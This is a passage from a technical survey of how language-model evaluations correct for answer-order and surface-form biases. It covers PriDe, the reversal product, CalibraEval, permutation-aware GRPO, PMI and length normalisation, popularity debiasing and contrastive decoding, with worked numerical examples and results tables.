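The method can work even when the model answers A every time. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. They had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, which saves memory but made its letter preference much stronger. It answered A in all four cyclic orderings, whatever the text. The right answer, flashlights and extra batteries, still had the highest average probability, by 0.38 to 0.24, because the model's probabilities depended on the texts as well as the letters. Khan and colleagues picked this example because averaging corrected it. Over 1,200 questions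 from four benchmarks, averaging raised the 4-bit model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8%. With unrounded weights, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.8% for this model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

Averaging over the cyclic orderings doesn't remove every effect of order. In the running example, iron comes directly after basalt in three of the four lists, so an effect of neighbouring options could remain. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure starting from the reversed list. When they compared one order from each set, the answers differed on 41.6% of questions for the smaller model and 27.7% for the larger one. After they averaged within each set, the answers still differed on 19.3% and 15.3%.

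Each extra order requires another run of the model. For evaluators who run models locally, Khan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 6 bits, which did not reduce accuracy in their tests and cut the data read per run to 39% of the usual amount. Testing two orders then requires reading less data than one run with 16-bit weights.

### Multiplying the probabilities from an order and its reverse

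Wei and colleagues use only two runs. They ask the question in the original order and in reverse, then multiply the two probabilities of each answer text:

$$\text{score}(o) = P_{\text{original}}(o) \times P_{\text{reversed}}(o)$$

The option text with the highest product is the final choice. Compared with the average accuracy of the two separate runs, this reversal product raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on MMLU, to 61.8%, and by 4.1 points on OpenBookQA, to 77.8%.

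Two orders can't put every text at every letter, so some of the preference can remain. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) works out which part. Reversing four options exchanges A with D and B with C. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the log-probability of whatever text is at A and has no other preference. Multiplying each text's probabilities from the two orders adds its log-probabilities, so the texts that were first and last each gain 0.3 and the middle two gain nothing. The combined scores therefore favor the two outer options. A preference that falls in equal log-probability steps from A to D cancels completely, because every text gains the same total.

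Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shape to the scores of real models on MMLU. A preference that declined steadily from letter to letter changed none of the final choices, while a preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. In the models' own preferences on four-option tests, about half of the variation between letters was of the kind that reversing the options doesn't remove.

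### How PriDe estimates the label prior

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, uses the cyclic orderings on only a small sample of questions. It estimates the label prior there and divides it out everywhere else. The method assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of a preference for the letter and a belief about the text beside it:

$$P(\ell \mid s) = \frac{\pi(\ell)\,c(o_{\ell,s})}{Z_s}$$

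Here *s* is one of the *K* cyclic orderings, $\pi(\ell)$ is the label prior for letter $\ell$, $o_{\ell,s}$ is the text at that letter, and $c$ is the model's belief about the text. $Z_s$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that neither the prior nor the belief depends on the order. Taking logarithms and averaging over the orderings gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_s \log P(\ell \mid s) = \log \pi(\ell) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \log c(o_{\ell,s}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \log Z_s$$

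Each text appears once under each letter, so the middle term on the right is the same for all letters. The last term doesn't depend on the letter. The average log-probability of a letter therefore equals its log-prior plus a constant, which the softmax function removes.

In the running example, A had probabilities of 0.40, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.50 in the four orders. Their geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm, is 0.315. The means for B, C and D are 0.218, 0.202 and 0.182. Rescaling the four means to sum to 1 gives 0.34, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. This is the same prior that changed the choice from A to B in the previous section.

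For a whole benchmark, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of questions, for example 5%, and run each one in all the cyclic orderings.
2. Answer these questions by averaging over the orderings, and calculate a prior for each of them.
3. Average the priors.
4. Run every other question once, in its original order, and divide the probabilities by the average prior.

The method doesn't need to know the right answers. An uneven answer key can't distort the prior either, as it can in batch calibration, because the right answer also visits every letter. The table compares the costs, in average runs per question:

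| Method | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| One order, no correction | 1 | 1 |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclic orderings | 4 | 10 |
| All orders | 24 | 3,628,800 |

All these methods need the probabilities of the letters. Gpt-3.5-turbo didn't provide them at the time, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, which made it expensive to test even one order of the options.

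PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second choice, as one would expect from an offset. Averaging over the cyclic orderings also changed some confident answers.

Zheng and colleagues also claim that the prior transfers between subjects. They estimated it on one of five sets of questions (four subject areas of MMLU, and ARC) and applied it to the others. The bias still fell, although accuracy dropped slightly when the sets were very different, for example when a prior estimated on the humanities was applied to ARC. They recommend estimating a new prior when the subject changes. This is sensible because RBCorr's offsets transferred poorly between data sets and estimating a new prior on a 5% sample takes little compute.

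### The three methods on one question

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.60 when X is labelled A and 0.70 when Y is labelled A. The model answers A both times, so swapping the options changes its choice from X to Y.

| | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds X, B holds Y | 0.60 | 0.40 | X |
| A holds Y, B holds X | 0.30 | 0.70 | Y |
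| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 | Y |
| Product, rescaled | 0.39 | 0.61 | Y |
| First order divided by PriDe's prior, rescaled | 0.445 | 0.555 | Y |
| Second order divided by PriDe's prior, rescaled | 0.445 | 0.555 | Y |

PriDe's prior is 0.652 for A and 0.348 for B, which are the geometric means of A's probabilities (0.60 and 0.70) and B's (0.40 and 0.30) after normalization. All three methods select Y because the model gives A a higher probability when A holds Y, but Y isn't necessarily the right answer.

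In practice, however, PriDe would use a prior averaged over other questions. Any prior for A between 0.60 and 0.70 leads to Y in both orders. If the average prior is 0.55, the correction is too small and the model still answers A both times. If it is 0.75, the correction is too large and the model answers B both times. In either case, the chosen text changes with the order. PriDe can thus reduce a general preference for A without making the model choose the same text in both orders of a particular question.

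### How often answers change, and where they land

Ok and colleagues studied this difference with 41 open-weight models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They used letter scoring and asked each question with its options in every cyclic order.

They start from a common measure of bias, which counts how often a model chooses each letter over all questions and orderings and takes the standard deviation of the shares. This pooled spread is zero if the model chooses every letter equally often. They prove that it is the product of two numbers:

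$$\text{pooled spread} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option text when the options are reordered. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares, computed only on those questions.

The proof uses the fact that each text appears under each letter once across the orderings. If the model chooses the same text every time, the question therefore adds one answer to every letter. Only questions where the chosen text changes can make the shares uneven, and they do so in proportion to their number.

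If a model answers 100 four-option questions, each asked in four orders so that every option appears once under each letter, it gives 400 answers. Suppose that on 60 questions it always chooses the same text, which adds 60 answers to each letter. On the other 40, its choice changes with the order, and the 160 answers are 80 A, 40 B, 20 C and 20 D. The letter shares for these 40 questions are 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, with a standard deviation of 0.153. Over all 400 answers, the shares are 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. Their standard deviation is 0.061, or 0.40 × 0.153, because the choice changes on only 40% of the questions and the other answers are spread evenly across the letters.

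The formula is exact only if every text appears equally often at every letter. When Ok and colleagues used four randomly chosen orders, the two sides of the formula typically differed by about a sixth.

Two models can therefore have the same pooled spread for different reasons. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, had nearly the same pooled spread as Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The larger model rarely changed its answer but strongly favored one letter when it did, while the smaller one changed its answer often and favored one letter only slightly.

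More accurate models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate across all model and benchmark combinations. Part of this correlation is mathematically unavoidable, because a question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its four orderings. A model with 90% accuracy can therefore flip on at most 40% of questions. But the correlation was almost as strong where this limit had no effect. Within a benchmark, flips were most common where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. The skew was related to the label prior, and the answers that changed mostly landed on the letters that PriDe's prior favoured.

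Testing only the four cyclic orders misses some of the instability. The models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders had an average flip rate of 47% across those orders, compared with 38% across the four cyclic ones.

### What PriDe and the reversal product change

Ok and colleagues then applied the corrections to the same saved probabilities, estimating PriDe's prior on 5% of the questions and testing on the rest. The table covers the benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

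| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy range | Rank reversals | Accuracy | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The accuracy range is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy in the answer-moving test, which puts all the correct answers at one letter at a time. Rank reversals are pairs of models whose relative order on a benchmark changes in at least one of the cyclic orderings.

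PriDe and the reversal product reduced the accuracy range by similar amounts but differed in their effect on the flip rate, which PriDe left about the same. PriDe stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping and made another 2.7% start flipping. As in the two-option example, a prior can be too weak or too strong for a particular question. A variant of batch calibration had much the same effect as PriDe.

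This also explains why PriDe didn't make the ranking of models more stable. Two models can change places only if some of their answers become right or wrong when the order of the options changes. A preference for one letter probably has little effect on the ranking, because the right answers in each ordering are spread over all the letters. The reversal product removes many of these answer changes, so fewer pairs of models changed places. Adding PriDe to the reversal product reduced the accuracy range further but did not change the rankings.

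The reversal product stopped the model's answer from flipping on 15.9% of questions. The model became consistently right on about three in five of these, nearly 10% of all questions, and consistently wrong on the rest. The last column doesn't show this gain in consistently right answers. It looks like a drawback because the share of questions that the model gets wrong in every ordering rose by more than accuracy did.

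Whether the new consistent errors matter depends on the evaluator's purpose. In nine out of ten cases, the model settled on the wrong option it had already chosen most often across the different orders, so the product is a fair measure of which option the model tends to choose overall. But an evaluator who treats agreement between orders as a sign of correctness will be misled more often, because more of the agreeing answers are now wrong. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting flip rate, skew and accuracy together.

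### Choosing the better of two texts

The same bias appears when a model judges which of two responses is better. If it prefers the response labelled A, the order of the responses can decide the winner. A common remedy is to ask in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie, but this discards information.

CalibraEval, a method by Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, learns a correction from such disagreements without knowing the right answers. It runs each sampled comparison three times: normally, with the responses listed in the opposite order but keeping their letters, and with the letters exchanged. The three probabilities of A are $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The method then looks for an increasing function *g* that minimises the sum of

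$$[g(s_0) + g(s_2) - 1]^2 + [g(s_0) - g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0) - g(s_2)]^2$$

The first term is zero if a response gets the same corrected probability under either letter, and the second is zero if its position makes no difference. Setting every probability to 0.5 would satisfy both, so the third term rewards a clear decision. In the two-option example, the first term is zero when g(0.60) + g(0.70) = 1. Since *g* increases, g(0.60) must then be below 0.5 and g(0.70) above it, so the model chooses Y both times. With two options, CalibraEval and PriDe therefore both move the threshold above which the model chooses A, but CalibraEval fits that threshold directly to make the answers agree.

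Li and colleagues tested CalibraEval on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known winners. They measured agreement between the reordered versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For gpt-3.5-turbo, kappa was 0.20 without correction, 0.28 with PriDe and 0.32 with CalibraEval. CalibraEval optimises agreement on the test questions themselves, so accuracy is the more independent check. Accuracy was 65.3% without correction, 66.4% with PriDe and 67.1% with CalibraEval. GPT-4o started with a kappa of 0.83, and neither method changed it by more than 0.01.

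### Training a model to ignore the order

A correction at test time has to be repeated for every question, whereas training can change the model itself. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If each order of the options counts as a separate prompt, a model can earn high rewards in one order and fail in another without being penalized for the inconsistency.

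The adapted method groups five orderings of each question's options: the four cyclic orderings and the reversed list. An answer gets one point for being right and another for matching the group's most common choice, and loses a point for failing at either. The method then compares each answer's reward with the group's average. For pairwise judging, the group consists of the two possible orders.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, where the model judges pairs of responses, and on TinyMMLU, a small selection of MMLU questions. Consistency on MT-Bench is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same winner in both orders. On TinyMMLU, it is the share of the 24 option orders that lead to the most common answer, averaged over the questions.

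| Method | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench consistency | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 59.6% | 25.2% | 54.2% | 68.9% |
| None, with chain of thought | 68.7% | 68.2% | 62.4% | 74.3% |
| PriDe | 65.6% | 46.2% | 59.7% | 69.5% |
| CalibraEval | 62.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 67.9% | 81.9% |

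Most of the permutation-aware model's improvement over the untrained model came from writing out its reasoning, which helped the untrained model too, and from ordinary GRPO, which achieved most of the remaining gain. The new grouping added 7.4 points of consistency on MT-Bench and 4.0 on TinyMMLU, but only 1.9 and 0.6 points of accuracy. It had a larger effect on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Qwen3-8B's majority answer over all 24 orders was right on 56.7% of questions with the new grouping and 43.8% with ordinary GRPO.

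Training is useful for making a judge more reliable, but it can't correct a benchmark score, because the new score measures a changed model that has also learned from thousands of training questions.

### Order effects in the models of 2026

Recent models still react to order, but how much depends on the task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked ten commercial and open models to grade film reviews from 1 to 5, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". The share of grades that changed meaning ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. This is a harder test than reordering ordinary options, because a scale on which 1 is the best grade is unusual. When Wang and colleagues tried PriDe with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share of changed answers rose by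 0.7 percentage points.

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the effect can be hard to distinguish from chance. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models 535 MMLU questions in the four cyclic orderings, and asked the first ordering a second time:

| Model | Answers that differ when the same order is repeated | Answers that differ between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
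| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

gpt-6-luna was the only model for which reordering the options changed clearly more answers than repeating the question in the same order. When a model's answers vary randomly between runs, an evaluator testing for order effects therefore also has to repeat some questions in the same order. Otherwise, the random variation would be counted as sensitivity to order.

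## Correcting for the length and commonness of answer texts

Reordering the options cancels a model's preference for a letter but not its preferences for particular answer texts. These matter most in answer-text scoring, which favours common wordings and also favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the raw score.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, asked GPT-3 why a bar had closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. Both are good answers, but the second was about 55 times less likely.

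### Wordings that compete for probability

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from one another. In one of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a whirlpool bath, a puddle, a cup and a coffee cup. Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.35, "bath" 0.20, "whirlpool bath" 0.05 and "puddle" 0.10. The three wordings for a bath have a total probability of 0.60, but "puddle" still scores higher than "whirlpool bath", the only one of the three among the options. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of each answer would solve the problem, but nobody can list them all.

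An evaluator can at least check whether the missing wordings could matter. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show that they can't change the choice if

$$1 - \sum_i P(a_i \mid x) < P(a_{\text{first}} \mid x) - P(a_{\text{second}} \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability outside the options, and the right side is the top option's lead over the runner-up. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to at most 0.45, which is still below 0.55. In the running example, A had 0.32 and B had 0.28 before the rescaling, and 0.20 fell outside the four letters. The condition fails because 0.20 is more than A's lead of 0.04. B would overtake A if enough of the 0.20 belonged to other ways of giving B's answer, such as the word "iron".

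Listing the options in the prompt makes the condition much easier to meet. When the prompt also included two solved examples in the same format, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have changed at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers. The problem therefore mainly affects base models that don't see the options.

### Four scoring rules and a case where they disagree

Evaluators use four main rules to score an answer text *a*:

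| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| No normalisation | $\log P(a \mid x)$ |
| By token | $\log P(a \mid x)$ / number of tokens |
| By character | $\log P(a \mid x)$ / number of characters |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid u)$ |

In the last rule, *u* is a short prompt without the question, such as "Answer:". PMI measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the prompt includes the question. Some programs count bytes instead of characters. The two counts are the same for plain English text, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes.

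Suppose a question has a short answer and a long one with these scores:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −4.0 | −6.0 | Short |
| Characters | 8 | 20 | |
| Raw score per character | −0.50 | −0.30 | Long |
| Score without the question | −5.5 | −6.5 | |
| PMI | 1.5 | 0.5 | Short |

The long answer wins on the per-character score because its lower total log-probability is spread over more text. The short answer has the higher PMI because the question makes it about 4.5 times as likely, compared with 1.6 times for the long one. The PMI result depends on how likely each answer is estimated to be without the question. If the short answer's score without the question were −4.4 instead of −5.5, its PMI would be only 0.4 and the long answer would win.

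In the terms used earlier, length normalisation gives each answer its own slope and PMI gives each its own offset, so both can change the choice. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalisation may work as a rough substitute for PMI. If all tokens are about equally common, an answer's length is roughly proportional to its log-probability without the question. But length normalisation divides by the length, while PMI subtracts the log-probability, so they can still disagree.

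Some evaluators prefer to measure answer length in characters rather than tokens because token counts depend on the model's tokenizer. Gu and colleagues reply that this dependence doesn't matter, since the evaluator only ranks answers scored by the same model with the same tokenizer.

### Why PMI helps on some tests and hurts on others

Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 tests, using eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with no solved examples in the prompt. PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the tests, depending on the model. The table gives the results of the largest GPT-3 model on five tests. Its third column is the accuracy of choosing the answer that is most likely without the question.

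| Test | Chance | Without the question | Raw score | By token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI was more accurate than the raw score on the three tests where the most common-sounding answer was right less often than chance, and less accurate on the two where it was right more often. On OpenBookQA, the right answers tend to be less likely texts than the wrong ones, so penalising likely texts favours the right answer whether or not the model uses the question. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, many wrong endings sound odd even without the passage. An ending's probability without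 the passage is therefore useful evidence, which PMI removes. COPA, a two-option test of causes and effects, doesn't fit this pattern. The most likely answer without the question was right 56.0% of the time, but PMI still raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2%.

Holtzman and colleagues attribute PMI's gains mainly to competition among wordings, and they tested this by reversing the COPA questions. When a question offered two possible causes of one effect, for example, the model scored the effect after each cause instead of scoring the causes. No wordings compete in this version because the scored text is always the same. If competition had been lowering the raw scores, accuracy should have risen. It rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one, which is weak support for their explanation. The reversal also made some sentences less natural, which may have hidden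 part of the benefit.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that reducing competition did not always improve accuracy. Listing the options in the prompt left almost no room for competition, but it made two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, less accurate. PMI always helped when the prompt left out the options. When the prompt included them, PMI generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models in the study, which did best when they saw the options.

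They also point out that PMI penalises answers that fit many questions, such as "water" in elementary science, even when they are right. Choosing the answer with the highest PMI is mathematically the same as choosing the answer that makes the question most likely, and an answer that fits many questions makes any one of them only slightly more likely.

### How OLMES assigns a rule to each benchmark

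The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model, so Gu and colleagues fix one rule per benchmark in the OLMES standard. They compared the four rules on 15 base models. The table shows average accuracy under answer-text scoring.

| Benchmark | None | Character | Token | PMI | OLMES rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 49.0% | PMI |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 68.4% | PMI |
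| OpenBookQA | 33.0% | 42.5% | 44.2% | 54.1% | PMI |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 78.7% | 76.5% | 70.0% | Character |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 61.2% | Character |
| MMLU | 39.5% | 42.2% | 41.9% | 42.2% | Character |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.6% | 77.3% | 64.1% | Character |
| Social IQa | 51.5% | 57.4% | 56.2% | 53.0% | Character |
| BoolQ | 77.4% | 77.8% | 77.4% | 70.5% | None |

Gu and colleagues use PMI for the first three benchmarks because some of the answers have unusual wordings, such as "whirlpool bath". They use character normalisation for the next five because it gave the best or nearly the best results and, unlike PMI, needs no extra scores. A tenth benchmark, WinoGrande, uses no normalisation because its two options have the same continuation, so every rule picks the same option.

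Gu and colleagues rejected the rule with the highest average only for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Counting the space before each word, "yes" has four characters and "no" has three. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.54 and "yes" 0.46, their log-probabilities per character are −0.205 and −0.194, so "yes" scores higher only because it is longer. Gu and colleagues regard the resulting gain as an accident.

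For the other eight benchmarks in the table, the chosen rule has the highest or joint highest average on the same questions used for the reported scores. Choosing a rule this way is a form of tuning, even though it trains no model. The reported accuracies may therefore be slightly higher than if the rule had been chosen on other questions. The effect is probably small, because there are only four candidate rules, all models share the chosen one, and some gaps are far too large to be chance. On OpenBookQA, PMI was the best rule for all 15 models.

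A shared rule can still suit some models better than others. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 2 7B scores higher than the newer Llama 3 8B with PMI (74.2% to 69.9%) but lower with character normalisation (72.7% to 74.2%). OLMES also scores every model with both letters and answer texts and reports the higher result, so it makes a second selection by accuracy, separately for each model. An evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing the rule and the format on one set of questions and reporting accuracy on another.

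### Labels made of several tokens

Length normalisation can also overrate long answers, because the later tokens of a familiar phrase are easy to predict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, show this with topic labels such as "Health" and "Business & Finance". If "Health" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.98 and 0.99, the longer label's total probability is only 0.049. But the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.365, so it beats "Health" after normalisation even though its first token is unlikely.

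Their correction, normalised contextual calibration, divides this average by the same average for an input without content:

$$\frac{P(a \mid x)^{1/m}}{P(a \mid u)^{1/m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the label. If the averages for content-free inputs are 0.20 for "Health" and 0.34 for "Business & Finance", the ratios are 1.50 and 1.07, so "Health" is chosen again. With a single content-free input, the logarithm of the ratio is the label's PMI divided by its length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense average over five such inputs.

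They tested the method on eight text-classification data sets with five solved examples in the prompt. These are macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Data set | Raw | By token | Contextual calibration | Normalised contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 83.8 | 85.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 42.3 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| DBpedia | 83.4 | 80.0 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 41.0 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |
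| Banking77 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| Average of all eight | 54.2 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

Contextual calibration, applied here to whole labels, performed very poorly on most of the data sets. Its score of 1.0 on DBpedia, which has 14 labels, is about what a model would get by giving the same label every time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that short labels have a high probability even when the input has no content, so dividing by that probability penalises them too heavily and pushes the predictions towards long labels. Contextual calibration uses the same formula as PMI, apart from the choice of content-free inputs, so PMI's good results on questions with a few options don't carry over to every set of labels.

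The new method did worse than raw scores on AG News, which has four labels, and SST-5, which has five. The solved examples already show the model nearly all of these labels, so Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the correction unnecessary there. They report that the method also helps with multiple-choice questions.

### When models prefer the longer option

Summed log-probability favours short answers, but a model that sees all the options in its prompt can favour long ones. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It used GPT-4o to rewrite descriptions of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food so that the right option was shorter or longer than the three wrong ones.

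When the options didn't name the species, lengthening only the wrong ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on birds from 62.8% to 45.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 54.5% on the same test, but on dogs it fell from 69.2% to 57.5%. The longer wrong descriptions contained more details that didn't match the image, which should have made them easier to rule out.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then tried PMI and length normalisation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows its accuracy on the birds:

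| Correction | Right answer shorter | Right answer longer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 93.4% | |
| PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% | +0.5 points |
| Length normalisation | 41.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 points |

Both corrections helped when the right answer was shorter and hurt when it was longer. The same happened with dogs, and when the options included species or breed names. PMI raised the score by almost 20 points when the right answer was shorter and lowered it by almost 19 when it was longer, so its effect on a benchmark's score depends mainly on how long the right answers are.

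The direction of the length-normalisation result is puzzling. Dividing a negative log-probability by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which should favour long options, so the division can't explain the result by itself. Scoring the options' texts instead of their letters might account for part of the change. The PMI result is easier to interpret.

### Famous wrong answers

Models may also favour an option because it names something famous. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* with 12,210 questions, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views. They kept each question and its right answer but changed the three wrong options. In the baseline version, they chose the wrong options at random. In the "popular trap", all three were more popular than the right answer, and in the reverse version they were meant to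 be less popular.

Abdallah and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option for DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the trap, where every wrong option is more popular than the right one. That design largely forces the result, so changes in accuracy are more informative. On 874 questions that require combining several facts, the trap lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1% to 58.7% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. But Llama 3 8B barely changed, from 44.9% to 45.5%, and Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

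The distribution of errors gives better evidence for the smaller models. In the trap, Llama 3 8B answered 54.5% of the questions wrong and chose one of the two most popular options on 51.7%. Two of the three wrong options therefore accounted for about 95% of its errors, compared with 67% if the errors had been spread evenly.

The proposed mitigation, PopDebias, multiplies each option's probability by a weight that falls with popularity:

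$$w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\text{pop}_i}{\max_j \text{pop}_j}$$

A small regression model, trained on about 10% of the questions and their right answers, estimates the strength *b* for each question. In one example, four options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and popularities of 0.92, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.40. With *b* at 0.73, the weighted values are 0.107, 0.131, 0.144 and 0.102, so the choice moves from the first option to the third.

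In the trap, PopDebias raised Llama 3 8B's score from 45.5% to 67.0% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 76.1%. These gains are weak evidence of what the models know, because the right answer there is always the least popular option, and a program that always chose that option would score 100% without reading the question.

The reverse version is a fairer test, since a penalty on popularity should lower accuracy when the right answer is the most popular. Accuracy still rose by an average of 2.2 points for the eight models reported. However, Abdallah and colleagues used the baseline question wherever they had too few candidates less popular than the right answer. That may have happened often, because many of the right answers are obscure.

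PriDe, the letter correction described earlier, changed the accuracy of four models in the trap by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. The effect is small because PriDe removes only the preference for a letter and keeps the model's score for each text. If fame adds 0.5 to the log-probability of a wrong answer wherever it appears in the list, PriDe keeps the 0.5 as part of that answer's score. Averaging each text's log-probability over the cyclic orderings also keeps the full 0.5. Neither method removes a preference for long options, provided that preference doesn't depend on the letter. To remove either preference, an evaluator needs information about the texts themselves, such as their length, page views or probability without the question.

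## Subtracting a weaker model's scores

An evaluator can also use a second, weaker language model to find answers that score well for superficial reasons. Small models are even more biased towards common and repetitive text than large ones, so the evaluator can score the options with both models and lower the scores of those that the small model scores too highly. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced this technique to make language models write better stories and articles.

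### The difference between two models, and a cutoff

Li and colleagues ran a large model beside the smallest model of the same family, for example OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, beside OPT-125M, with 125 million. At each step of the writing, a token *y* gets the score

$$\log P_s(y \mid x) - \log P_w(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the text so far, $P_s$ is the strong model's probability and $P_w$ the weak model's. In one example, the strong model kept repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". It gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the difference strongly favoured it.

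But the difference alone is a poor guide. The strong model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of only three in a billion, but that was about 40,000 times the weak model's probability, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so "orn" scored almost zero even though it was the obvious way to finish "unicorn".

Li and colleagues therefore keep only the tokens that satisfy

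$$P_s(y \mid x) \ge \alpha \max_{v} P_s(v \mid x)$$

With α at 0.1, the paper's usual setting, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the strong model's most probable token. This cutoff removes "NetMessage". It also ensures that "orn" is chosen, because no other token can reach a tenth of its 0.99 probability. Without the cutoff, a score for similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

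The cutoff has much less effect when there are only four options. In the running example, the strong model's top probability is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.04 and all four options remain.

### Keeping the strong model's own score

Subtracting one model from the other discards how probable the strong model finds each option. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a version that keeps this information:

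$$(1+\beta)\log P_s(y \mid x) - \beta \log P_w(y \mid x)$$

The number β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0 only the strong model's scores count, and as β grows the result approaches the plain difference. O'Brien and Lewis mostly use β = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

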